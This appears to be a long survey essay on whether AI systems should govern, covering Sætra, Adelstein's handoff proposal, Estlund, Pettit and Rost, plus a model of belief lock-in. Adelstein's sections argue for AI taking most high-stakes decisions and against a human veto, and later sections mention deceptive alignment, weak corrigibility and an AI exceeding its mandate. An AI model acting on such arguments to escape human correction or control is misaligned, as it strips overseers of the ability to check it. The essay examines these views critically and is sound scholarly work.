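| Decides within goals that people set | Sætra | It makes better policy than people do, people can settle the goals without settling the policies, and better policy is a good enough reason to give it power |
| Sets the goals as well | Adelstein | It is also better than people at ethics, someone can establish this, and the benefits outweigh people's loss of control |

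### Sætra's AI technocracy

Sætra imagines a society that finds a "magical decision box" of unknown origin. People give the box goals and constraints, and it returns policies. In rigorous tests it does significantly better than human experts and makes no major errors, but nobody can work out how it reaches its answers.

Sætra's case for using something like the box has three premises. The first is that we should judge policies by a society's fundamental moral values, and that the first purpose of politics is to find those values. The second is that we should adopt whichever policies serve those values best. The third is that AI is better than people at finding and carrying out such policies in some areas, including complex economic and social questions. Sætra assumes the third premise for the sake of argument, and says that the case does not hold until it becomes true. The defence is "shallow"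 partly because it sets aside bias, privacy and freedom to concentrate on five political objections.

One objection, which goes back to Aristotle, is that people need to take part in politics to live fulfilled lives. Sætra replies that few people take much part now. If politics dealt only with fundamental values, more people might be able to follow it and join in.

A related objection is that people will not regard a government as legitimate if they play no part in it. Sætra answers that in an AI technocracy, everyone would be equally free to debate society's values and equally excluded from making policy. People could also help design the algorithms. In one project, WeBuildAI, this kind of participation improved the efficiency of a service that transports donated food, and people thought the service's decisions were fairer.

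The prediction that people would reject such a government may also be wrong. Lechterman's *The Perfect Politician* reports a 2021 IE University survey in which 51% of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI. Support was over 75% in China, 40% in the United States and 31% in Britain. These figures bear only on legitimacy in Weber's sense, which depends on what people accept. Replacing some politicians is also a much smaller step than replacing the government.

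Others object that machines are incapable of morality and so should not make decisions that affect people's wellbeing. Sætra points out that this would rule out even the systems that help a car brake, and thinks the real issue is who answers for the decision. The braking example works as an argument against a total ban, but someone could accept such systems and still think a machine should not decide who receives a pension.

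The transparency objection is that people cannot control what they do not understand. Sætra replies that politicians already depend on experts whose reasoning they cannot follow, and that we can judge policies by their results. Judging by results is reasonable for traffic lights, where the results appear within days. A pension reform may take 30 years to show its effects, and even then nobody will know how the alternative would have turned out.

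The last objection is that nobody would be accountable. Sætra suggests holding the system's producers legally responsible, or setting up a human council to supervise it.

Sætra concludes that an AI technocracy could survive these objections under certain conditions. People must be able to step in when the system fails and to scale back its use. Someone must monitor it for bias, especially because most AI developers aim to make a profit. Above all, people must keep democratic control of society's fundamental values and goals.

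That last condition is harder to meet than it looks, because goals conflict. Sætra cites the AI Economist, a system whose tax policies raised productivity and reduced inequality in a simulation. A policy that does both requires no trade-off, but another might raise output by 2% and make the poorest tenth slightly poorer. If citizens have said only that they value both prosperity and equality, the system has to decide how much of one is worth how much of the other, and so sets part of the goal itself. Citizens could settle every such trade-off themselves, but then they would be making policy again. Sætra accepts that technical questions are also political, but does not say where to draw the line between goals and policies.

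### Adelstein's case for handing off

Adelstein would remove that line. In the essay, written during a visit to the research organisation Forethought, Adelstein argues for a "handoff" in which AI systems come to make most high-stakes decisions. Adelstein wants this only for systems that reflect on moral arguments and change their values when the arguments are good.

The argument rests on virtue, intelligence and speed. Adelstein sees less of a limit on how compassionate or honest AI systems could become, because developers can build them with moral aims, whereas people evolved without any such aim. Much more intelligent systems would also make better decisions on hard questions, such as how to share out the resources of space or how to stop small groups from using new technology to threaten a civilisation. And if technology advances very quickly, some decisions may be needed faster than any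 human could make them.

Adelstein also argues that human control could itself preserve terrible moral errors. Almost every past society practised oppressive discrimination, fought unnecessary wars or allowed torture, and it would be suspicious if ours were the first to make no grave mistakes. Adelstein's main example is the suffering of wild animals, which most people have never considered. A future example could be the treatment of digital minds, or conscious AI systems. Adelstein expects them to vastly outnumber humans if they are possible, and fears that people would disregard them.

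Adelstein compares three futures to show how much is at stake. In the best, the world follows the right values. In the second, it follows a compromise between reasonable moral theories. In the third, which Adelstein expects if humans stay in charge, it follows no moral theory. Adelstein guesses that the second future would have less than a tenth of the value of the best, and the third less than a tenth of the value of the second. If so, the third would have less than 1% of the value of the best.

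Nobody can measure such fractions, and they support arguments on both sides. Adelstein notes that the ideal world according to totalism, a theory of population ethics, might be actively bad according to another theory. Totalism counts only the total amount of welfare, so it can favour a vast population whose lives are barely worth living. If so much depends on choosing the right theory, an AI system that confidently chose the wrong one could also lose almost everything.

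Adelstein therefore sets six conditions for handing over most critical decisions:

- Alignment: there is strong evidence that the system is not secretly scheming. The evidence could come from good conduct when it had the chance to misbehave, or from research into its internal workings.
- Philosophical aptitude: the system wants to find the moral truth, sometimes reaches views that people don't hold, and changes its mind in response to new evidence.
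- No lock-in: it remains willing to revise its values and does not try to make its current ones permanent.
- Coherence: its preferences are stable and change only for good reasons, which is not yet true of AI systems.
- Intelligence: its abilities match the decisions it takes, and it is immensely superior to people before it takes most of them.
- Testing: it has done well at lower-stakes work, such as running a company, and people have then spent a period making high-stakes decisions in consultation with it.

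### Votes, vetoes and taking control back

Most people would lose their say under this plan. Adelstein replies that democracies already delegate decisions to representatives and deny children the vote, and that participation may be valuable only because it leads to good decisions. Humans could also keep full control of the solar system, leaving AI systems to decide about the rest of space.

Adelstein adds that keeping humans in control might disenfranchise far more beings than a handoff would. If digital minds deserve political rights, they would soon outvote humans, so people could keep control only by denying them those rights. Citing Nick Bostrom's estimate that there could be a quadrillion digital minds for every human, Adelstein argues that a handoff would benefit billions of beings for each person who lost power. Anyone who thinks a right to self-government can't be traded for benefits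 to others will reject this calculation. The argument also depends on digital minds being conscious and on their votes reflecting their own interests. A commenter on the essay at Forethought warned that powerful people would mass-produce digital minds to vote for them.

Adelstein also worries about power grabs. One proposal is an international project to build the governing systems, or strict rules about who may build influential AI. Another is to act only on plans that leading models from several companies all accept, while investigators check for collusion. The same reader doubted this would help, since a conspiracy would need only a few companies.

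Adelstein opposes the compromise of letting AI advise while humans keep a veto, comparing it to letting a novice veto the moves of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. This is the track-record argument applied to government, and it has the same limit, since a veto can still help if people use it where the system is weak. Adelstein also argues that people would veto the recommendations that correct their moral errors. If an AI system proposed drastic action to help wild animals, they would probably ignore it, just as many people who conclude that eating meat is wrong keep eating it.

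On lock-in, Adelstein answers that human control can also become permanent, and that humans have kept harmful institutions going for very long periods. An early handoff should ideally be reversible through a legal process like a constitutional convention. But the two risks are not equal, because people who keep power can hand it over later, while people who have given it up can recover it only if the system lets them. The condition against lock-in does not remove this difference because it concerns the system's values, and a system could revise its values every year without ever giving up control.

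The post *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* (2026) suggests that AI systems might choose to hand decisions back, so it recommends keeping human institutions in place. A commenter replied that the institutions could remain in place while the people in them lost the ability to govern. Reviewing an AI system's proposals does not teach anyone to produce their own, and if the system performs well, nobody will notice the loss.

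A reversible handoff also conflicts with Adelstein's main reason for handing over power, since people could take it back as soon as the system told them something unwelcome. In a podcast interview for Forethought, Adelstein and Fin Moorhouse discussed whether to "tie ourselves to the mast" instead, as Odysseus did so that he could not steer towards the Sirens.

### Who vouches for the system

Much of this argument assumes that the system has good character. Readers at Forethought objected that companies and states control AI systems more completely than anyone can control a person, because they can rewrite them. Adelstein replied that a system under a corporation's influence presumably would not be virtuous, and that the essay supports handing off only to virtuous systems. One reader answered that a company could build a virtuous system, wait until it governed, and then alter it. This is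 a serious gap, because the six conditions describe the system at the time of the handoff, and none requires that nobody can change it afterwards.

Someone also has to decide whether the conditions are met. On alignment, Adelstein expects techniques for examining AI systems to improve, and says that in 500 years we will either know whether we have solved the problem or be dead, though our deaths would come too late to inform the decision.

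Judging whether a system is good at ethics is harder still, because there is no agreed list of right answers. In a second essay, *Can AI do philosophy?*, Adelstein gives about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AI systems that find the right answers to important moral questions. Adelstein suggests two ways to build them. In the first, philosophers grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, the best of those systems grade the next generation, and so on. This relies on people being better at recognising good philosophy than at producing it. The second, which comes from Carl Shulman, is to train systems that reason in different ways, see which do best on questions with checkable answers, and then trust those on ethics.

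Adelstein admits that equally skilled philosophers might keep disagreeing, and that methods that work in physics might not work in ethics, but still expects more capable AI systems to come closer to the right answers than people do. In the interview for Forethought, Moorhouse doubted that having systems grade their successors would work as well as the plan requires.

The alignment and aptitude conditions can also conflict. A reader at Forethought asked why a system aligned with human values would endorse a morality that differs from them. Adelstein can answer that alignment here means the absence of scheming, so an aligned system may openly disagree with its makers. But when it recommends something that horrifies them, its judges will have to decide whether the recommendation is a moral discovery or a fault in the system.

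Those judges would be the same people whose moral blindness is supposed to justify the handoff. Adelstein's position is consistent if people can recognise a good moral reasoner but rarely act on its advice. But then it is puzzling why people who would ignore advice about wild animals would give power to a system they expect to act on it. Adelstein compares the handoff to leaving the future to later generations, who will also have different values. But people have to leave the world to later generations, whereas a handoff is supposed to be a choice. Adelstein doubts it will remain one, because competition favours whoever turns decisions over to more capable systems. If that is right, the essay is less useful for deciding whether to give up control than for deciding what kind of AI to build before we lose it.

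## The case that superior capability gives no right to govern

Suppose an AI system met all of Adelstein's conditions, and everyone agreed that it was honest, wise and better at making policy than any parliament. David Estlund, a philosopher at Brown University, would still deny that it had a right to govern. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), Estlund accepts that some people know better than others how to govern, but denies that this entitles them to do it. Estlund calls the inference from "you know better" to "you may rule" the expert/boss fallacy.

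In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher sets out the argument that Estlund resists. Its premises are that political decisions can be better or worse by a standard that doesn't depend on how they were made, and that some people are better than others at identifying the right decisions. Its conclusion is that decisions are more likely to be legitimate if those people have most of the power. Estlund grants that some people know better and rejects only the conclusion. One could instead deny that such people exist, but a similar denial about AI would get weaker as the systems improve, and Estlund's objection would not.

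### Power that every reasonable person could accept

Estlund requires power to be acceptable from all qualified points of view. A point of view is qualified if it is reasonable, which excludes bigots and fantasists but includes many people who are simply wrong. If anyone with a qualified point of view could reasonably reject an arrangement, nobody may impose it, even if it would work well. This is a version of what John Rawls and others call public reason. Mulligan, in *On the Compatibility of Epistocracy and Public Reason*, gives the example of a law justified only by biblical command. On this view, the justification fails because some reasonable people don't accept it, even if the theology is correct.

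Estlund applies the requirement to John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes. He agrees that education improves political judgement. But a reasonable citizen might suspect that educated people also tend to share some bias, perhaps an indifference to the poor, that does more harm than their education does good. Estlund calls this the demographic objection. The citizen doesn't have to prove that the bias exists or even say what it is, because the history of rule by privileged groups is reason enough to suspect one.

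Mulligan replies that an objection this easy to raise would also defeat democracy. Condorcet's jury theorem is one argument that democracies decide well. If each voter has a 52% chance of picking the better of two options, and their errors are independent, a majority vote among more than 2,633 of them is more likely to be right than a despot who is right 98% of the time. But a reasonable citizen might suspect that voters share biases that cancel this advantage. Mulligan cites the economist Bryan Caplan's finding that the American public underestimates the benefits of markets and of dealing with foreigners, and studies that found racism cost Barack Obama votes in 2008.

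These biases have more evidence behind them than the unnamed ones that Estlund's citizen suspects. Mulligan concludes that if suspicion is enough to rule out Mill's scheme, it also rules out democracy and every other plausible government, so it can't be a sound objection to any of them. Gibbons also argues, in *Are There Demographic Objections to Democracy*, that the reasoning behind the demographic objection extends beyond epistocracy.

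Estlund defends democracy by arguing that it has less to justify than unequal voting does, because a voter on the losing side has to obey the majority this time, while unequal voting formally and permanently subjects some people to others. Mulligan answers that if all coercion needs a justification, the natural default is no government, and points out that US federal agencies already make binding rules that voters have little control over.

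Mulligan's reply seriously weakens the acceptability requirement, at least if suspicion alone counts as a reasonable objection. It weakens the expert/boss point less, because even if democracy lacks a justification that every reasonable person could accept, it doesn't follow that superior knowledge provides one.

Estlund (2019), in *Epistocratic Paternalism*, considers a reason to favour democracy that doesn't depend on anyone's suspicions. People in a democracy are still ruled by others, but symmetrically, so nobody has legal power over you that you don't also have over them. People may have a right not to live under any less equal arrangement.

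This idea is hard to apply to rule by an AI system. Citizens would still be equals among themselves, since none would have more power than another. But if the system counts as a ruler, it has power over everyone that nobody has over it. If it is only a tool, whoever can rewrite it rules everyone else.

### The usual objections, applied to an AI ruler

Goldstein, in *Epistocracy and the Commitment Problem*, sorts objections to epistocracy into those about legitimacy, knowledge, abuse of power and the make-up of the ruling group. The philosopher Sean Donahue argues in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy* that the most popular objections fail against AI epistocracy, which he defines as rule by a system that is more likely to make correct decisions than any humans, individually or collectively. How many of the objections fail depends on how much of that definition can be taken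 for granted.

Kogelmann (2022) argues in *Finding the Epistocrats* that nobody can identify competent voters. A competent voter must reason well, follow current events, know some social science, know which policies are morally permissible, and be motivated to vote accordingly. An exam can test the knowledge and the reasoning but not the motivation, because people who lack it will lie. Indirect signs of good character don't help for long. Suppose volunteers are usually more moral than average, so officials give them the vote. People who want power will then start volunteering, and volunteering will stop being a sign of good character.

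Kogelmann's objection about volunteering also holds against an AI ruler until someone can verify its motives. An AI system seems easier to examine than a person, because engineers can run copies of it through thousands of invented temptations and study its internal workings. But if developers train a system until it behaves well in tests, its good behaviour may show only that it has learned to pass them. AI safety researchers call the worst case deceptive alignment, in which a system appears to share its developers' aims during evaluation but pursues different ones in use. Donahue's definition rules this out by stipulation, but citizens choosing a real system would have no such guarantee.

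The complaint that experts are a biased group is weaker against AI, since a machine belongs to no class or race. *Does the Demographic Objection to Epistocracy Succeed?* argues that even some forms of human epistocracy escape this objection, and that the objection to the other forms relies on questionable empirical assumptions. Danaher reports the legal scholar Tal Zarsky's suggestion that automation could protect minorities by limiting officials' discretion, and that some people may dislike automated profiling because they expect human officials to favour them. Danaher doesn't endorse this, because programmers can build their own biases into a system. Estlund's version of the objection also requires only a reasonable suspicion of bias, and people have grounds for that suspicion if a system learned from human records.

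Kogelmann also argues that a vote gives people some protection even when they don't use it. In the 2020 US election, 70.9% of eligible white voters took part, compared with 58.4% of other eligible voters. Politicians still had some reason not to antagonise the groups that voted less, because those groups could have turned out in larger numbers next time. People without a vote have no such deterrent, and under an AI ruler nobody would have a vote. Whether epistocracy would therefore be more unjust than democracy is, for Kogelmann, an empirical question that nobody has enough evidence to answer.

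The people who control an AI system still have the usual motives to abuse power, even if the system itself looks less likely to do so because it has no relatives to enrich and no fear of prison. Danaher considers the objection that the real threat comes from the programmers, not the algorithms, and replies that giving power to programmers would just create another epistocracy. The abuse objection therefore no longer applies only if nobody can redirect the system for their own purposes, but then nobody can correct it if it goes wrong.

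### A people's own moral record

Donahue offers another objection, which would apply even to a faultless system. The Collective Moral Achievement Objection is that no form of epistocracy gives a people adequate opportunity to develop a collective record of meaningful moral achievement. Individuals under an AI ruler could still be brave or generous, but their country could do little that was right by its own decision.

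Suppose a country abolishes the death penalty after 40 years of campaigns and lost votes. Its citizens have changed their minds, and they can reasonably take pride in what they did together. If an AI ruler had abolished it 40 years earlier, the country would have had the same law sooner, but its citizens would not have achieved it themselves.

It would also have executed fewer people. A prisoner on death row could fairly object to dying so that fellow citizens can take credit for a reform later. Donahue identifies a real loss but doesn't establish that it outweighs the injustices a better ruler would prevent. The objection is more persuasive when delay does little harm, or when a community is deciding what kind of place it wants to be. It is also weaker against Sætra's proposal, which leaves society's goals to the people, than against Adelstein's.

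### Does opacity make a government illegitimate?

Danaher's argument, which dates from 2016, concerns systems that already exist. By algocracy Danaher means a system of government in which algorithms collect and organise the information behind decisions, and so limit what people in that system can do. A tax office might use an algorithm to pick targets for audit only when an official asks, or let it issue demands that an official may cancel, or leave everything to it. Danaher sets aside the worry that such systems gather data secretly and concentrates on opacity, meaning that people can't follow how the systems reach their results. The argument has three steps:

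1. Legitimate decision-making procedures must allow people to take part in them and understand them.
2. Growing reliance on algocratic systems limits how far people can do either.
3. Such reliance is therefore a threat to legitimate decision-making.

Danaher illustrates the second step with Amazon's warehouses. An algorithm puts each item wherever there is space, so unrelated products sit side by side and workers need the software to find anything. They know why the system exists, and it wastes less than the old one, but no person could keep track of it. Danaher fears that governments will likewise adopt systems that work well and gradually lose the ability to understand them.

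Danaher argues that respecting people as equals means letting them examine the factors behind a decision that coerces them, though not every line of code. It isn't enough for citizens to know roughly what a system does, for instance that it picks out likely tax evaders. Giving people access to these factors is hard because companies and agencies keep their methods secret, because programs that learn from data often can't produce explanations of their outputs, and because each program interacts with many others. But Danaher also thinks that results matter to legitimacy, and that better tax collection and less bias could justify some loss of understanding.

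Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, replies that opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of duties that rulers owe to the public. An English jury gives no reasons for its verdict, but few people think that this alone makes a conviction illegitimate, since the defendant has had a public trial and may appeal. By contrast, an official who stops someone's pension and refuses to explain why may leave them no way to challenge the decision.

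Volkov then argues that algorithmic decision-makers do not seem to have these duties in the relevant sense, so the standards we use for human governments apply to them with less force. Volkov concludes only that critics of algocracy need a different argument, not that algocracy is legitimate. This step is less convincing because people put the algorithms in place. A minister who owes pensioners an explanation still owes it after handing their files to a machine. Volkov's argument is most plausible for systems that no human official answers for, which many people would find the most worrying.

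Abiri (2026) takes the opposite view in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, arguing that opacity makes a system less legitimate, however accurate it is. For Abiri, power is legitimate if the people subject to it can recognise it as rightfully exercised, and they can't do that without an explanation they understand. This argument works only if "recognise" means more than "believe", since people might accept an opaque system that gave them good public services. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) argues that critics of automated decisions have largely appealed to legitimacy without engaging with the philosophical work on it.

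### Why a kind ruler is not enough

Philip Pettit's theory of freedom as non-domination holds that unchecked power makes people unfree even if nobody uses it. The standard example is a slave whose kind master may let him do anything. The master could withdraw that permission at any time, and the slave could do nothing about it. The theory therefore supports an objection to rule by the more capable that doesn't depend on opacity or on doubts about the ruler's competence.

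*Digital Domination* (2025) distinguishes Pettit's view of freedom from the more familiar idea that freedom is the absence of interference. For Pettit, people are unfree when they are subject to a power they don't control. Someone who takes your favourite seat on the Metro interferes with your plans without doing you any injustice, and Pettit observes that an alcoholic may even thank you for locking the drinks cupboard.

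A benevolent AI ruler that nobody can check fails Pettit's test for the same reason the kind master does. Even if it never made an unjust decision, people would depend entirely on its continued good behavior. Improving its character wouldn't help, because they would still have no control over it. Pettit holds that a state can coerce its citizens without dominating them only if they share equally in controlling it.

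*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) extends a similar worry to AI advisers. Authority among equals is conditional because those who grant it can withdraw it. The paper argues that authority would become unconditional if a superintelligent system shaped political decisions, since nobody would be qualified to resist its judgment. That conclusion is too hasty, because a patient can refuse an operation without refuting the surgeon. A parliament could likewise reject a proposal it couldn't fault, though it might not dare to.

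People who understand freedom as non-interference will say that Pettit gives too much weight to what a ruler could do and too little to what it will do. Many people would feel freer under an AI ruler that has treated everyone fairly for 50 years than under a corrupt parliament that they can vote out. Defenders of non-domination can answer that this record gives people no means of defending themselves if the AI starts to treat them unfairly. But Pettit's standard is also hard for democracies to meet, since a permanent minority has little control over the majority.

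### Rost's six conditions

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) combines several of these objections into a test for any proposal to let an AI system govern. Tony Rost is an independent author who directs an organisation that studies the governance of advanced AI.

Rost applies the test to a fairly modest arrangement in which a single superintelligent system has a limited job, such as checking that states comply with a treaty. Human governments keep all their other powers, can suspend or dissolve the system, and must renew its mandate at regular intervals. Rost also assumes that the system genuinely tries to do its job. Even so, four of the six conditions fail because of the gap in capability, not the details of the design.

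| Condition | What it requires | What goes wrong | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | People can assess the reasons for decisions | The reasoning goes beyond what human minds can follow | None without new political theory |
| Non-domination | People can contest decisions and overrule the system | The gap in capability gives it power that nobody can control | None without new political theory |
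| Subsidiarity | The system acts only where lower levels of government can't cope | Its success creates pressure to widen its job | Better institutions |
| Resilience | Government survives if the system fails | Everything depends on one system | Better institutions |
| Accountability | Overseers can inspect, question and sanction it | All three kinds of check weaken together | Technical progress, at least in part |
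| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | There is no proven way to make a system this capable accept correction | Technical progress, perhaps |

Rost expects the system's job to grow in several ways. Legislatures may hand over new areas because it did well in the old ones, and each transfer may be democratic. In a crisis, the system may exceed its powers, and grateful governments may approve this afterwards. The boundaries of its job will also be vague, since a treaty on emissions affects farming, trade and taxes. Rost suggests setting legal limits on the system's mandate and having an independent body enforce them. Using several systems that check one another could reduce the danger of depending on one.

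Rost also argues that the checks on a ruler fail together when the ruler is an AI system far more capable than its overseers, because each check depends on their ability to evaluate the system for themselves. They can't follow its explanations, judge its answers or know when to replace it. With a central bank, legislators can still question the governor and eventually appoint a new one, even if the bank explains itself badly.

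A natural objection is that a test built from democratic theory was bound to fail an AI ruler. Rost replies that the same test gives mixed results for existing institutions. Central banks largely meet its standard for accountability, while algorithms in criminal sentencing partly fail its standard for legitimacy. This answers the charge that the test fails everything, but it doesn't answer someone who rejects the democratic standards and thinks good results are enough. To that person, Rost replies that judging results also requires an independent evaluator, and that a far more capable system might influence the measures people use to judge it.

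### Do rulers and ruled need comparable minds?

Rost's main premise is that theories of government assume rulers and ruled have roughly similar minds. Rawls's citizens must be able to follow the reasons they are given, Pettit's to tell when power is arbitrary, and Raz's to judge an authority's record. A diligent reader can follow a judge's 200-page opinion because judges and readers think in much the same way, but diligence wouldn't help with reasoning that no human mind could perform.

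A system can far outperform people without reasoning in ways they can't follow. Suppose one outperforms every tax office because it reads 50 million returns in an afternoon, but a clerk could check any single inference it makes. Its reasoning would be very long but still comprehensible. Rost argues that a superintelligent system would lose its advantage if it had to reason in ways people can follow. This may be true of some problems, but superior performance alone doesn't establish it. Rost concedes that if people lack only the tools to read the system's reasoning, the failure of legitimacy becomes an engineering problem.

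Guardianship raises a different problem for the premise. Parents govern small children, and courts appoint guardians for people with severe dementia, who may be unable to understand or contest the guardian's decisions. We accept this partly because other adults can check the guardian. So perhaps the governed don't need minds comparable to their ruler's, as long as someone with a comparable mind is watching on their behalf. Other AI systems might do this, but people would still need a way to know that those systems were honest. Guardianship is also a poor model for governing competent adults, since we impose it only on people who can't manage their own affairs.

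Rost's definitions are also a problem. Rost calls a gap in capability radical once overseers can no longer evaluate the system well enough to keep the usual checks working, so those checks fail by definition when the gap is radical. Someone still has to show that a particular system has opened such a gap in a particular job, and the fact that it is more capable than its overseers isn't enough to show this.

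### Central banks, courts and limited delegation

People who deny that capability gives a right to govern can still support letting AI systems make some decisions. Lazar (2024) argues in *Governing the Algorithmic City* that people can properly exercise power through algorithms if they have the authority to do so, follow legitimate procedures and serve justified ends. An elected government could therefore give an AI system a limited task, as it does with a central bank. The system's authority would come from the government, not from the system's own abilities.

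Many democracies let unelected experts run monetary policy because politicians are tempted to stimulate the economy in the short term even when doing so causes inflation. Central bankers publish minutes and testify before legislators, who have economists of their own to advise them. Anyone can see whether inflation is close to its target, and politicians choose the bank's next leaders. An AI system could take on a similar job if its mandate were narrow, the public could measure its results, and officials could replace it without needing its help.

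Traffic control might meet those conditions. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* points out that police can enforce traffic laws but can't direct every vehicle on the road, whereas an AI system could. It argues that refusing the benefits of such a system would be hard to justify, as long as everyone affected has good reason to accept its outputs. Somebody still has to decide whether ambulances, buses or commuters go first, and that decision should stay with people who answer to voters.

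Albania's plan for public contracts is a harder case. *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (The Regulatory Review, 2025) reports that the government announced an AI avatar would select all its suppliers, to eliminate corruption and bias in contracts worth more than a billion dollars a year. The task is limited, but success is much harder to measure than inflation because nobody can easily observe how much corruption the system has prevented. A company that loses a contract will also want to know why. Under the central bank model, Albania would need officials who could audit the choices and overturn bad ones.

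Unelected people can legitimately hold even greater powers. Constitutional judges, for example, can strike down laws that a majority supports. But they give reasons that other lawyers can criticise, and a large enough majority can usually amend the constitution in response. An AI system that struck down laws would need to be open to challenge in the same ways.

Judges already use AI as an adviser. Schneier on Security's *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* reports that in 2023 a Colombian judge became the first to publicly use AI in making a ruling, and that the District of Columbia Court of Appeals used ChatGPT in 2025 to help with an interpretation. *State v. Loomis* (2016) concerned COMPAS, an older program that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes. Rost recounts that the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS when sentencing, as long as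 they received warnings about its limits and didn't let it determine the sentence.

The court applied something like the expert/boss distinction, but the result was not very reassuring. The developer treated the program's workings as a trade secret, and the court could not compel disclosure. Later research found that COMPAS predicted no better than untrained volunteers. A judge who doubts such a program can still form an independent view of the offender, but this is harder to do with confidence when the program has a much better record than the judge.

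### Where the position is weakest

The expert/boss point is hardest to defend when the difference in competence is very large. Estlund compares political equality with the right to run your own life, which has an exception for serious incompetence. For example, an adult may stop a small child from running into the road. The exception doesn't apply just because someone else would choose better, so a brilliant investor has no right to take over the finances of a person who manages adequately. Estlund suggests interference is justified only if the person falls below some threshold of competence and the interference prevents sufficiently serious mistakes.

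Like Brennan's minimum standard, this threshold protects a reasonably competent electorate from a ruler that is merely better, unless the threshold rises as better alternatives appear. But voting is more like managing everyone's savings than managing your own, and we are more willing to interfere with choices that harm other people. If voters were incompetent enough and the alternative good enough, their right to an equal say might be overridden. Estlund doesn't think democrats must lose this argument, but he insists that they need an answer to it.

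It is also hard to say when people may reject good advice. Suppose an AI system's plan for a pandemic would save 200,000 more lives than the plan a parliament prefers. The expert/boss point means the system may not impose its plan, but it doesn't follow that parliament may turn the plan down. Unlike the patient who refuses an operation, legislators would be risking other people's lives. If they have a duty to accept the system's advice whenever it is reliable and the stakes are high, they keep the right to decide but will rarely be justified in rejecting that advice.

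## How reliance on AI could fix beliefs in place and run down shared knowledge

A parliament that nearly always accepts an AI system's advice still needs evidence from outside the system to notice when the advice is wrong. That evidence could lose its influence even if no company or government deliberately shapes the system's answers. People might keep gathering it but give it less and less weight, because the AI keeps repeating their earlier beliefs back to them. Or they might stop gathering it, because the AI's advice is so good that they no longer see the need.

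### Counting the same evidence again

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, built a mathematical model of people who learn from an AI system that is learning from them. Imagine 100 people trying to estimate the temperature of a lake. The process repeats in rounds:

1. Each person takes a new measurement, which contains some random error.
2. The AI reads everyone's current estimate, along with how confident they are in it, and combines them into an estimate of its own.
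3. Each person combines their own measurements with the AI's estimate, which they treat as independent evidence.
4. The AI reads these updated estimates, and the cycle starts again.

The mistake is in the third step. The AI's estimate already includes each person's measurements, so people who treat it as independent count their own evidence again. This makes them more confident, and the AI treats their extra confidence as new evidence and passes it on to everyone else.

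Qiu and colleagues show that beliefs lock in when

(N − 1)λ1λ2 > 1

Here N is the number of participants including the AI, so there are N − 1 people. λ1 is the AI's trust in each person, and λ2 is each person's trust in the AI. A trust of 1 means taking the other party's stated confidence at face value. A trust of 0.2 means acting as if the other party had a fifth of the evidence it seems to have, and a trust above 1 means relying on its belief more than on your own.

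Suppose both trust values are 0.2. With 100 people, N is 101 and the product is 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4. Confidence is multiplied by 4 each time it travels from people to the AI and back. That trip takes two rounds, so circulated confidence roughly doubles each round (the square root of 4 is 2), while each person's fresh evidence adds just one measurement. If both trust values are 0.05, the product is 0.25, and circulated confidence halves each round.

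The table gives an example of this for an AI that takes no measurements itself. The table shows confidence as the number of measurements a person's belief seems to be based on.

| Round | One person's measurements | Everyone's measurements | Each person's confidence, trust of 0.05 | Each person's confidence, trust of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 500 | 6 | 33 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,000 | 12 | 906 |
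| 15 | 15 | 1,500 | 19 | 36,403 |
| 20 | 20 | 2,000 | 26 | 932,060 |

By round 20, with a trust of 0.2, each person is as confident as if they had seen 932,060 measurements, although the whole group has taken only 2,000. One more reading from the lake does not noticeably change what anyone believes.

The theorem concerns people's overall beliefs, which combine their own measurements with what the AI tells them. These beliefs settle on the exact truth if the product is 1 or less. If it is above 1, the probability that they do is zero, however long people keep measuring. (The paper's formula prints the symbol for private beliefs, which rest on a person's own measurements alone, but the proof is about overall ones.) Private beliefs approach the truth in every case, so when the product is above 1, people end up with enough evidence of their own to correct the mistake but give it almost no weight.

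Here, even an estimate that is wrong by a hundredth of a degree counts as "false". In the example with a trust of 0.2, the group's final estimate depends mostly on the first three rounds, and its typical error is only about 6% of the error in a single measurement. Someone working alone would need more than 200 rounds to do as well. Pooling evidence early is therefore useful, and the harm comes from being unable to revise the result. If the lake warmed by three degrees in round 30, the group's estimate would barely move. The model also assumes that people's mistakes are independent and tend to cancel out, so the initial error would be much larger if people shared a misconception at the start.

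### How much trust lock-in requires

The condition may be harder to meet than it looks. With 100 people, trust above 0.1 on both sides is enough, and with a million people, trust above 0.001 is enough. But an AI that learns from a million people will probably give each of them less weight than one that learns from 100. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge this, and remark that a poll of five million people may influence a reader less than a private discussion with five friends.

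Suppose the AI's trust in each person is 1/(N − 1), so that it averages people's confidence instead of adding it up. The number of people then cancels out, and the condition for lock-in becomes λ2 > 1, which means that users must trust the AI more than they trust themselves.

Many users may do that, and defenders of preemption would recommend it when the AI is more reliable. In the model, however, the AI knows only what its users have told it, while real systems also learn from books, scientific data and tests they run themselves. Qiu and colleagues list such independent abilities, along with people's own fact-checking, among the forces that work against lock-in, but leave open whether these forces would be strong enough to prevent it.

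Averaging protects people from false confidence, but it throws away information. If 100 people have each taken ten independent measurements, an AI that pooled them properly would be as confident as someone with 1,000 measurements, while one that averaged would be only as confident as someone with ten. A better approach would be to track which reports contain new evidence and which repeat old evidence.

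*Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) tested this idea by training language models to discount repeated reports. In each of three simulated rounds, the researchers gave a model one report from an AI and up to three from simulated people who were only passing it on, then added a piece of new evidence. The training reduced drift and related errors by 65% to 77% in one family of models and by 79% to 91% in another. However, the researchers knew where every report came from, while a company training on ordinary web pages rarely knows which pages were written by people who had consulted a chatbot first.

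### Simulated people and real conversations

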